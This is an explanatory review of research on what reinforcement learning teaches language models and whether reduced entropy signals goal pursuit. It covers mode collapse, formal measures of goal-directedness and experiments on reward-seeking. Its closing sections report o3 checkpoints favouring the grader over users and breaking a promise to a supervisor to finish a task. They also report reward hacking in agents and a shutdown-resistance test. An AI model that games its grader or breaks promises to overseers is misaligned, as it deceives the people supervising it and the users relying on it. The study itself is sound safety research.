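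They tested the idea with invented algebraic systems. In one, each element is a set of three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding letters as numbers from 0 to 25 and wrapping around after Z. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 percent became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. Token entropy fell rapidly early in the same runs, so training can make new problems solvable even while it lowers entropy.

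But 128 failures are weak evidence that a model could not solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has a 73 percent chance of failing that many times in a row. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, which is fair if a capability means being able to solve a problem in practice. The strategy of carrying out one operation after another is old, but the model now follows it with fewer mistakes. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

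### Combining skills

Results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

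Models do better when their training includes combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one feeds into the other. Training on these raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks does carry over to the individual skills.

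Every solution to a Countdown puzzle combines several calculations by nesting them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and could nest calculations in ways they hadn't met in training. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to have difficulty with expressions that had most of the nesting on the right.

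It is less clear whether a model needs examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five algebra problems if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has only the separate skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan's experiment began with a large pretrained model, which may already have learned to combine skills from its pretraining text. Their own finding that pretraining must contain consecutive steps supports this explanation.

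### ProRL with thousands of attempts

ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main case for very long training on ordinary language models. It extends GRPO with several measures against entropy collapse, including periodic resets of the reference model. Liu and colleagues argued that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve problems that its starting model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. The starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, not a base model.

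Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, repeated the comparison with up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. On a set of dice problems, the starting model solved none within four attempts, 54 percent within 2,048 and all within 8,192, while ProRL solved all of them within 32. The starting model could therefore reach these answers, but only with far more attempts than an ordinary user would make. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL still led at 16,384 attempts, solving 49 percent of the problems compared with the starting model's 35 percent.

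On a separate set of 3,404 questions about mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, ProRL solved 36 that the starting model never solved and failed 163 that the starting model had solved. For a later version, the counts were 48 and 175. A few of the starting model's successes may be lucky guesses, because a correct final answer could pass without anyone checking the reasoning.

ProRL also shows why token entropy is a poor guide here. On five mathematics tests, its model became less certain about each next token on average, with token entropy rising from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. Yet the model's final answers became more consistent, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

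### Starting earlier or with outside help

The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent, and pass@32 rose as well. When SFT came first, SFT raised pass@32 a good deal and GRPO then lowered it slightly. They conclude that sharpening arises only when reinforcement learning follows SFT, perhaps because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

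That conclusion is too strong. The measurements covered at most 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that base models can overtake the models trained directly from them with reinforcement learning, in some cases only after hundreds of attempts. The comparison also mixes skill with format, since the base checkpoints needed eight worked examples in the prompt while GRPO rewarded the correct layout. Some runs from very early checkpoints didn't improve at all, and the main figures leave these out. On the harder MATH problems, a model four times larger gained no more from GRPO, while 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning text in pretraining increased the gain substantially. This fits the grammar experiment, in which the material from pretraining determined what reinforcement learning could build.

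If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO learns nothing from its rewards. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by adding a few solutions from a teacher. They sampled each training problem 256 times, chose ten that the model rarely solved and ten that it never solved, and fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these. Then they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before the curriculum, the five models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. Afterward they solved 226 of these, but failed 38 that they had previously solved.

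The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new strategies, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Some of it may not be a gain in reasoning either. One of the starting models in this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15 percent of MATH-500 on one attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 94 percent for an earlier DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. A score that low suggests answers hit the length limit or failed the format check, and training could have fixed either problem without teaching the model any mathematics.

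### Looking inside a model during training

All this evidence comes from outputs. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. They planted errors in its solutions to GSM8K problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the errors from the network's activations. For this type of error, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other probes, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps.

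Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes a model's output but not its reasoning. The stable probe scores suggest that training didn't change how the model represents arithmetic errors. But a model could combine familiar operations in a new way and still represent a wrong number as it did before, so the probes can't rule out a new strategy. The training also had only a small effect to explain, raising accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the first checkpoint had already gone through 200 steps of RLVR.

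Bangera and Gupta also take a rise in pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, or three more of their 128 problems solved, as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start, but a rise in coverage doesn't prove this. On six other mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues found that after RLVR, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model solved 83 new problems but no longer solved 104 that it had solved before.

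Power sampling tests sharpening more directly, by sharpening the base model without training it. It favors answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that power sampling did not consistently reproduce the gain that GRPO gave Qwen3-4B on AIME problems. This rules out the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, but it leaves open selection by reward, which can favor a correct answer to which the base model assigned low probability.

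The same comparison shows phrasing and possibly strategy changing in different directions. Across 16 answers to a problem, the trained model used an average of 3.2 distinct openings, while the base model used 15.6. But the trained model reflected more on its work, a habit that was rare in the base model, and wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

### When each view is right

AI systems settled several open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can produce proofs that weren't in their training text. These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because pretraining, search and tools may have mattered as much. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, the same tools and a comparable number of attempts.

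The sharpening view fits short training runs on problems that the base model already solves sometimes. In these runs, the easiest way to earn more reward is to use the working method more often, and nothing pushes the model toward a different one. Most of the mathematics experiments behind the pass@k debate are closer to this case, and even ProRL's long run mostly made rare successes common.

Reinforcement learning can build a new strategy if the model already knows the component steps and has practised using them in sequence. Training must also discourage the old method, for example with a token limit that method can't meet, and include problems easy enough that early versions of the new method sometimes earn a reward. Even then, the new strategy may take thousands of updates to appear. If a necessary step is missing and every attempt fails, GRPO has no successful attempts to reinforce,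 and the model first needs further pretraining or a teacher's examples.

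## The argument from low entropy to a fixed goal

A base model can continue the same opening in many ways, but a post-trained model may continue it in one way nearly every time, which can make it seem as if it is pursuing a goal. The suggestion that lost entropy indicates a goal goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

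### The post, its correction and a retest

Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 tended to reply that there is no one answer, and it gave most tokens in the reply a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number.

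Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs. At 1.9 they still followed the template at first but soon turned into nonsense. Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. In one case Janus added that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, and the model still ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that each individual must decide whether to believe bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors and wrote that the model's behavior "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but did not claim to know what this meant.

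Janus blamed RLHF in the original title, then learned that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002 and announced the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Readers of the update found in OpenAI's documentation that the model had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. Most of those outputs came from models that had already been post-trained, and if some of these models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced their patterns in text-davinci-002.

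In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture repeated some of the tests with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model's answers did not concentrate on 97. On four random-number prompts, the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models showed no consistent difference in entropy. The researchers also retested a story whose narrator, a lawyer for a chatbot, had kept walking out in janus's tests. With davinci at a temperature of 0.3, someone left in six of ten continuations, so a base model at a low temperature can produce this ending too.

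Four prompts are too few to establish that RLHF doesn't change entropy, and the Conjecture team acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed a case where RLHF lowered it. But the best-known example of a model "collapsing under RLHF" came from a model trained without RLHF, and the collapse disappeared in its successor, which was trained with RLHF.

### Many writers, one writer, or larger scores

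In the discussion beneath the original post, a participant called xuan proposed that a base model works like a mixture of conversational agents. It first draws a goal g for the conversation, then words that suit the goal:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(g | prompt) · P(text | g)

where the sum runs over all goals. On a question about headaches, for example, a base model might write as a doctor, a worried forum user or a comedian. If raters give each answer a single score for how good it is, training shifts probability toward the goals that score well, and the doctor may be the only one left. Xuan predicted less collapse if raters judged several qualities separately, such as how interesting and how accurate an answer is.

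Gwern, a writer who has experimented extensively with GPT models, took this further. A base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of person is writing. According to gwern, a model no longer needs to do this after feedback training, because the writer is always the same bland composite of what the raters liked. This would explain why, in janus's results, text-davinci-002 still produced fairly even random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python programming session. Python's random-number function behaves the same whoever is typing, so fixing the writer would leave the numbers as varied as before. As a remedy, gwern suggested labelling each training example with the rater's identity, so that users could later ask for the answer of a new, fictitious rater.

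Both proposals describe goals that belong to the writer the model imitates. A model could write every reply in the voice of one helpful clerk without pursuing any goal across conversations. The proposals also don't easily explain the answer 97, since it is hard to think of a conversational goal for which 97 is the best random number.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, offered a more modest explanation. He thought much of the effect looked as if fine-tuning had simply scaled up all the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which reduces entropy without introducing any new aim. Christiano also pointed out that users often want low entropy. If a model assigns a claim 80 percent probability, a good reply is "probably" every time, whereas a model that imitates possible writers might reply "yes" four times out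 of five.

Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes which option ranks first. Text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, and also to that of code-davinci-002, the model it was more likely built on. Christiano acknowledged that fine-tuning does something slightly more sophisticated than scaling. Still, his explanation sets a useful standard, which is that behavior counts as evidence for a goal only if a base model at a low temperature would not also show it.

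### The argument in four premises

Janus only noted a resemblance, and the participants mostly discussed causes. A full argument from low entropy to a goal would need four premises:

1. Training lowers the entropy of the model's outputs.
2. Lower output entropy means lower outcome entropy, so the model reaches fewer kinds of result.
3. The model then favors one outcome across different prompts.
4. An outcome favored in this way is an end that the model pursues.

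The random-number model is one test of these premises, and the early ChatGPT is another. Gwern and other users found that ChatGPT wrote neat, rhymed four-line stanzas, often with a cheerful ending, even when they told it not to rhyme. In 2023, Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme. Even with 17 of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from the rhymed, regular form.

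The most striking case is an anecdote Christiano told janus. While he was at OpenAI, a team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation ended up describing a wedding party. It usually got there by a plausible turn in the story, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

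### From output entropy to outcome entropy

The premise that training lowers output entropy is often true, as the RLVR experiments show, but whether it holds depends on the method and settings. In the random-number case, supervised fine-tuning seems to have lowered entropy. The wedding model has no published entropy measurements.

When the whole output is one number, the output is the outcome, so their entropies are the same. If a model chooses evenly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100, its entropy is 6.7 bits. If it gives 97 a probability of 70 percent, the highest janus saw for a favorite number, and divides the rest evenly, its entropy is 2.9 bits.

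In longer texts, training can make wording much less varied without making any outcome less likely. It can also eliminate all but one outcome while leaving the wording almost as varied as before. Suppose a model writes 300-token stories with an average entropy of 1 bit per token, and each story ends with one of eight equally likely events. The choice of ending accounts for only 3 of the 300 bits. If training removed just those 3 bits, so that every story ended in a wedding, token entropy would fall by 1 percent.

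The wedding model may have reached nearly the same ending by varied routes. In the comment with the chess example, Gwern argued that the model's token entropy could have been normal or even high, with all sorts of mishaps on the way to the party. In ProRL, measured token entropy rose while final answers became more consistent. Low output entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a narrow range of outcomes, except when the output has almost no entropy left.

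### From one prompt to many

Even if the model nearly always reaches the same outcome on each prompt, the outcome may differ between prompts. For a set of prompts X and outcomes O,

H(O) = H(O|X) + I(O;X)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome when we don't know which prompt the model received. It is the sum of H(O|X), the uncertainty that remains once we know the prompt, and I(O;X), the uncertainty that knowing the prompt removes. A calculator has an H(O|X) of zero because each calculation has one result, but its I(O;X) is above zero because different calculations have different results. Training a model to answer correctly pushes it toward this pattern. A single favored outcome requires both terms to be small, and low entropy on individual prompts is evidence only about H(O|X).

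The random-number model doesn't meet this requirement. Its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, depending on the prompt, but when the prompt described a dice roll, it was the highest number. One participant found that the model assigned more than 73 percent probability to a six on a six-sided die. The reply about bugs also varied more than it seemed to. Another participant sampled the question alone and got the "no one answer" opening about 36 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for a clear and concise answer, more than 95 percent of replies were straightforward.

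The rhyming chatbot better meets the requirement, at least within poetry, because it rhymed across many subjects and requested styles. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that such models subtly steer unrhymed text toward rhyme. The wedding model also meets the requirement, though all the openings tested came from a collection of fiction.

Christiano attributes the difference to the reward. Text-davinci-002's training favored answers that addressed the user's request, so different prompts called for different answers. The sentiment model scored only the continuation and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so weddings would have earned the highest score however the story began. Gwern explains the rhyming similarly: raters find rhymed verse easy to judge, so they tend to reward it whatever the user asked for. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude wrote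 much more varied poetry, which Gwern attributed to training on written principles that don't favor any form of verse. If these explanations are right, the range of prompts that lead to a favored outcome depends on what the reward has in common across prompts, and we can infer little about that from entropy.

### From a favored outcome to an end

Under the definition used here, a recurring outcome is an end only if the model changes its means to keep reaching it. The attractors are weak evidence of this. The model returned to its usual ending after janus disturbed the text, but the edits left the original question and most of the template in place, and janus let the model continue at a temperature of zero. The ending would therefore come back as long as the same tokens remained the most likely, even by a small margin.

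The steps before the ending didn't support it either. One participant observed that the middle sentence of the reply contrasts with the one before it but doesn't affect the conclusion. It would have been better evidence of a goal if the model had found new reasons for the same conclusion after each edit. One of janus's edits did change the conclusion, and the model went on to write that bugs are probably real. Another participant got a similar recovery, apparently from a base model, when a wedding toast became wholesome again after an interjection that called someone a murderer. A model may therefore return to its usual course only because that continuation best fits the rest of the text.

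The right obstacle for 97 would be a prompt that forbids the number. A model that was trying to produce 97 might then write "ninety-seven" or "one hundred minus three", while a model with a biased habit would name its second favorite. No one has reported trying this, but the favorite changed easily from prompt to prompt, which makes a habit much more likely than a goal.

The rhyming chatbot did adapt its means in one respect, since it used different words to reach the same result. It had to find a rhyme for whatever word ended one line and lead a later line to that rhyme. Gwern thought this required some planning. Christiano suggested that a base model may look just as far ahead, and that fine-tuning only makes it commit to the continuations it has foreseen.

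However, the chatbot's knowledge of rhyme seems to have been patchy. Gwern reports that it described its rhymed poems as unrhymed and did badly on rhymes and puns outside its usual repertoire. GPT models process text in tokens that mostly hide how words sound, so the chatbot may have relied on memorized rhyming pairs. Another user tried some unusual words and got mostly good rhymes, with a few strange mistakes. If the chatbot can't tell that a poem rhymes, it probably isn't pursuing rhyme against the user's wishes when it fails to follow an instruction not to rhyme. Most of the steerability failures that Dierking and colleagues studied had a similar explanation.

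### The wedding parties

The wedding model comes closest to having a goal. It led different stories to a wedding through plot turns that suited each one, and when it used a section break, it reached a wedding by abandoning the story. Janus compared the break to power-seeking because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text and gives it more possible continuations. Janus also predicted that breaks would be more common after more training against the same reward, and when an opening left no short, plausible way to a wedding. A fixed habit of inserting section breaks wouldn't explain why their frequency would depend on the opening.

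As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further, so these predictions remain untested. The anecdote still shows that an outcome can recur across very different stories when they all have the same reward. A measurement of token entropy could easily have failed to detect this pattern.

But we can't tell from an anecdote how often any of this happened. Janus retold it from memory as "something like this" and didn't give the number of stories, the share that ended in weddings, the share that contained a section break, or the base model's rate for comparison. Ordinary fiction contains section breaks, and story collections put one story after another, so a base model will sometimes produce the same sequence by chance. If that sequence scored highly during training, the update would have made every token in it more likely, including the break. The model could then have learned the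 break as a habit, and a single example can't rule this out.

A better experiment would block a familiar way of getting a story to a wedding. The experimenter could make section breaks impossible, give the model openings set on a deserted ship or among animals, and count how many stories still reached a wedding. If the trained model's stories did so more often than the base model's, and in ways that were rare in training, the case that the model has a goal would be fairly strong, whatever its entropy.

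### The triviality objection

One could defend the last premise by defining an end more broadly, but then every behavior would imply a goal. The random-number model would have the goal of saying 97, and the program that always prints the same line would have the goal of printing it. For every deterministic system, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, and the system maximizes it perfectly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if it applies to whole histories of actions.

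High entropy is no protection against this. Suppose we define the utility of a text as the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and look for the policy q with the highest expected utility plus entropy:

E_q[log p(y)] + H(q) = −KL(q, p)

Here p is the base model's distribution and y is a text. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the base model is the best policy. By this standard, a base model that writes a different story every time pursues a goal as successfully as a model that always outputs 97.

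A description of this kind cannot predict behavior, because we have to observe the behavior before we can write down the utility function, and observe it again if the prompt changes. A useful claim about a goal has to be simpler than the list of behaviors it explains, or predict what the system will do in situations we haven't seen. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to build in one of these requirements.

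### Goals that predict behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict the system. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses.

To calculate it, choose a decision and a utility function U, which says how good each result is. Then work out how a system with that utility function would act at each level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of option d is

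π_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all options d′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes certain. Each of these distributions has the highest entropy possible for its expected utility, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it. Finally, choose the β that best predicts the actual behavior and subtract the score of a random guess:

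MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d)] − log(1/n)

where n is the number of options and E averages over what the system really does.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so its MEG is 0.19 nats. If it always goes toward the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69 nats, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always going toward it.

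The score depends heavily on what counts as a result. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if we allow enough utility functions, so it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. The definition makes it easy to see why. If any utility function over texts is allowed, one of them reproduces the model's own distribution exactly, and on a given prompt x the measure becomes

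MEG = log n − H(Y|x)

where n is now the number of possible texts of a given length. Goal-directedness in this sense is just low entropy under another name. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, GRPO lowered token entropy from about 0.37 to 0.018 nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.9 nats per token, so the model would have scored about 97 percent of the maximum before GRPO and 99.8 percent after it. A measure that finds a model almost perfectly goal-directed before reinforcement learning has started can hardly show that reinforcement learning gave it a goal.

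MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. For a coding agent, the decision could be the commands it runs, and the outcome could be whether the tests pass. Many sequences of commands lead to passing tests, so the agent no longer scores higher just for repeating itself.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. The agent's score fell toward zero as its moves became more random. The paper also enlarges the goal from one square to four and scores policies that are optimal for each version. The score for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies then did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Since these policies were all optimal, the differences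 in their scores reflect how demanding the goal was.

MEG alone still can't test whether a system's ends stay fixed while its means vary, because it measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations where the system was observed. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation may help separate true goals from spurious ones that predict behavior only in familiar conditions. They add that for systems that follow instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Otherwise, a model that reliably does whatever users ask could appear to have no goal.

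### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera respond to the triviality objection by counting. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal, or nearly so, for many more reward functions than others. They define goal-directedness as a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The numerator is the chance of getting policy π by drawing a reward function at random and then choosing a policy near-optimal for it. The denominator is the chance of getting π by choosing every action at random. A ratio of 1 means π is no more typical of reward-maximizing systems than of random ones.

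Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, and at each step it can stay where it is or go to the other room. A random reward function gives each room a value, and one room is almost always worth more than the other. The best policy is to go to the better room and stay there.

| Policy | Chance as a random policy | Chance under a random reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
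| Go to B and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Never move | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

All four policies are deterministic and have zero entropy. The measure picks out the two that end in the same room from either starting point, which is close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system. It also gives a sensible result for the random-number model. If a random reward function assigns a value to each number from 0 to 100, each number has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best, the same as its chance of being chosen under a random policy. A model that always outputs 97 therefore gets a G of 1, which is evidence neither for nor against a goal.

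Xu and Rivera also use a stricter version in which the random reward functions are sparse, so only a few states or transitions earn a reward. This favors policies that work toward distant results and rules out most of the convoluted reward functions that could explain any behavior.

The ratio can rarely be calculated directly, so they train a classifier to tell which sampling method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common in its training data and the classifier gives a 90 percent chance that a policy came from a random reward, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. They tried this on 10,000 small environments with 10 states and four actions each. Policies that could reach many other states were more likely to come from a reward function than policies that stayed in one state. In environments with random transitions, however, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies,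 so the classifier had little basis for telling the two sampling methods apart.

Their test on language models is much less convincing. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on arithmetic problems, training on every token of the answer in some runs and on only one or ten random tokens in others. A classifier could distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations, even on a different set of problems, so the amount of training signal leaves a detectable trace. But a model trained on one random token per answer has no obvious goal that a model trained on every token lacks, so the classifier may have detected something unrelated to goals.

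### Which goal the behavior fits

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs through a maze toward cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behavior fits all three. They also object to how MEG treats unreachable goals. If the maze has no cheese, every mouse scores zero, even one searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept a related limit. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't mean that a goal is absent.

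The problem gets worse when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may bluff by moving away from it, and predicting either mouse requires modeling what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system and depends on the choice of model.

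This is a good reason to distrust a single number for how goal-directed a language model is. It matters less when comparing particular goals, because different goals would lead to different behavior once the situation changes. The wedding model's goal could be a wedding, any happy event or a high score from the sentiment model, and the stories in the anecdote fit all three. If an experimenter ruled out weddings in the prompt and the stories turned to births and reunions, "weddings" would be too narrow a description of the goal. To tell whether the goal is happy events or a high score, the experimenter would need to find text that the sentiment model scores highly even though nothing happy happens in it, then see whether the wedding model learns to write it.

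## Experiments that test what a trained model pursues

Suppose one coding model aims to write programs that do what the user wants, and another aims to get a high score from whatever grades its work. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both write the same code. An experiment can tell them apart only if the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### The same behavior from different causes

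A model's success in training can be misleading about what it pursues. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Every question began with the label A or B. Alice answered correctly under A and refused under B, and Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model spoke as each character about half the time.

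They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40 percent to zero.

The entropy of the choice between characters fell from about 1 bit to almost nothing. Anyone who tested only questions with label A would have seen a model that reliably tries to answer correctly, but a different label made it stop trying, even though the label had no bearing on the question. A model's behavior can therefore narrow almost completely without the rewarded outcome becoming an end. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two characters, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary training.

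Good behavior can also come from a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid puzzles for testing AI safety into text. One puzzle tests whether an agent resists being shut down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible safety score on it. According to its reasoning, it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when the shutdown followed, concluded that it had picked the item up.

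### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran what is probably the most direct test of a reinforcement-trained language model's ends. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A high score isn't enough to show reward-seeking, because a model can earn one without any concept of a grader.

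Some models write about graders in their reasoning. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also said that a grader rewarded even ones. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 explicitly chose to satisfy the grader. However, a model may act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs and observed what the models did.

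They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no examples of such behavior to imitate.

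Both copies then solve the same programming problems. If the first writes comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. Both copies have read praise for both styles, and the main difference is who gives it.

The documents need a second party because an earlier version with only one did not work. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too.

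The size of the effect is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. Log-odds make it easier to compare styles that a model uses almost always or almost never, since their rates have little room to change.

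To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method detected the direction of the change. Comparisons between two stages of training are therefore more trustworthy than conclusions about a single model.

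### The grader's pull during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They tested every pair of parties on three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop immediately. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

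On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint favored the grader more strongly than the early one did, regardless of which party the grader was paired with. The estimated probability that the effect had grown was close to 1 for all three pairs that included the grader. Pairs without the grader changed much less, so the late checkpoint hadn't just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

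The rise varied by task. On short Python problems, it was clear for every pair that included the grader. On practice exercises that the model solved as an agent, the probability of a rise was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the opposing party. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the grader very probably gained influence relative to EU law but probably lost some relative to users. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differ, though the models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

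Quotation marks are a harmless matter, but the same method also works for honesty. In one task, an agent needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and a supervisor grants the rights only if the agent promises never to use that tool. The agent can break its promise and finish the job, or keep its promise and fail. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they said the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, from about 300 attempts each:

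| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

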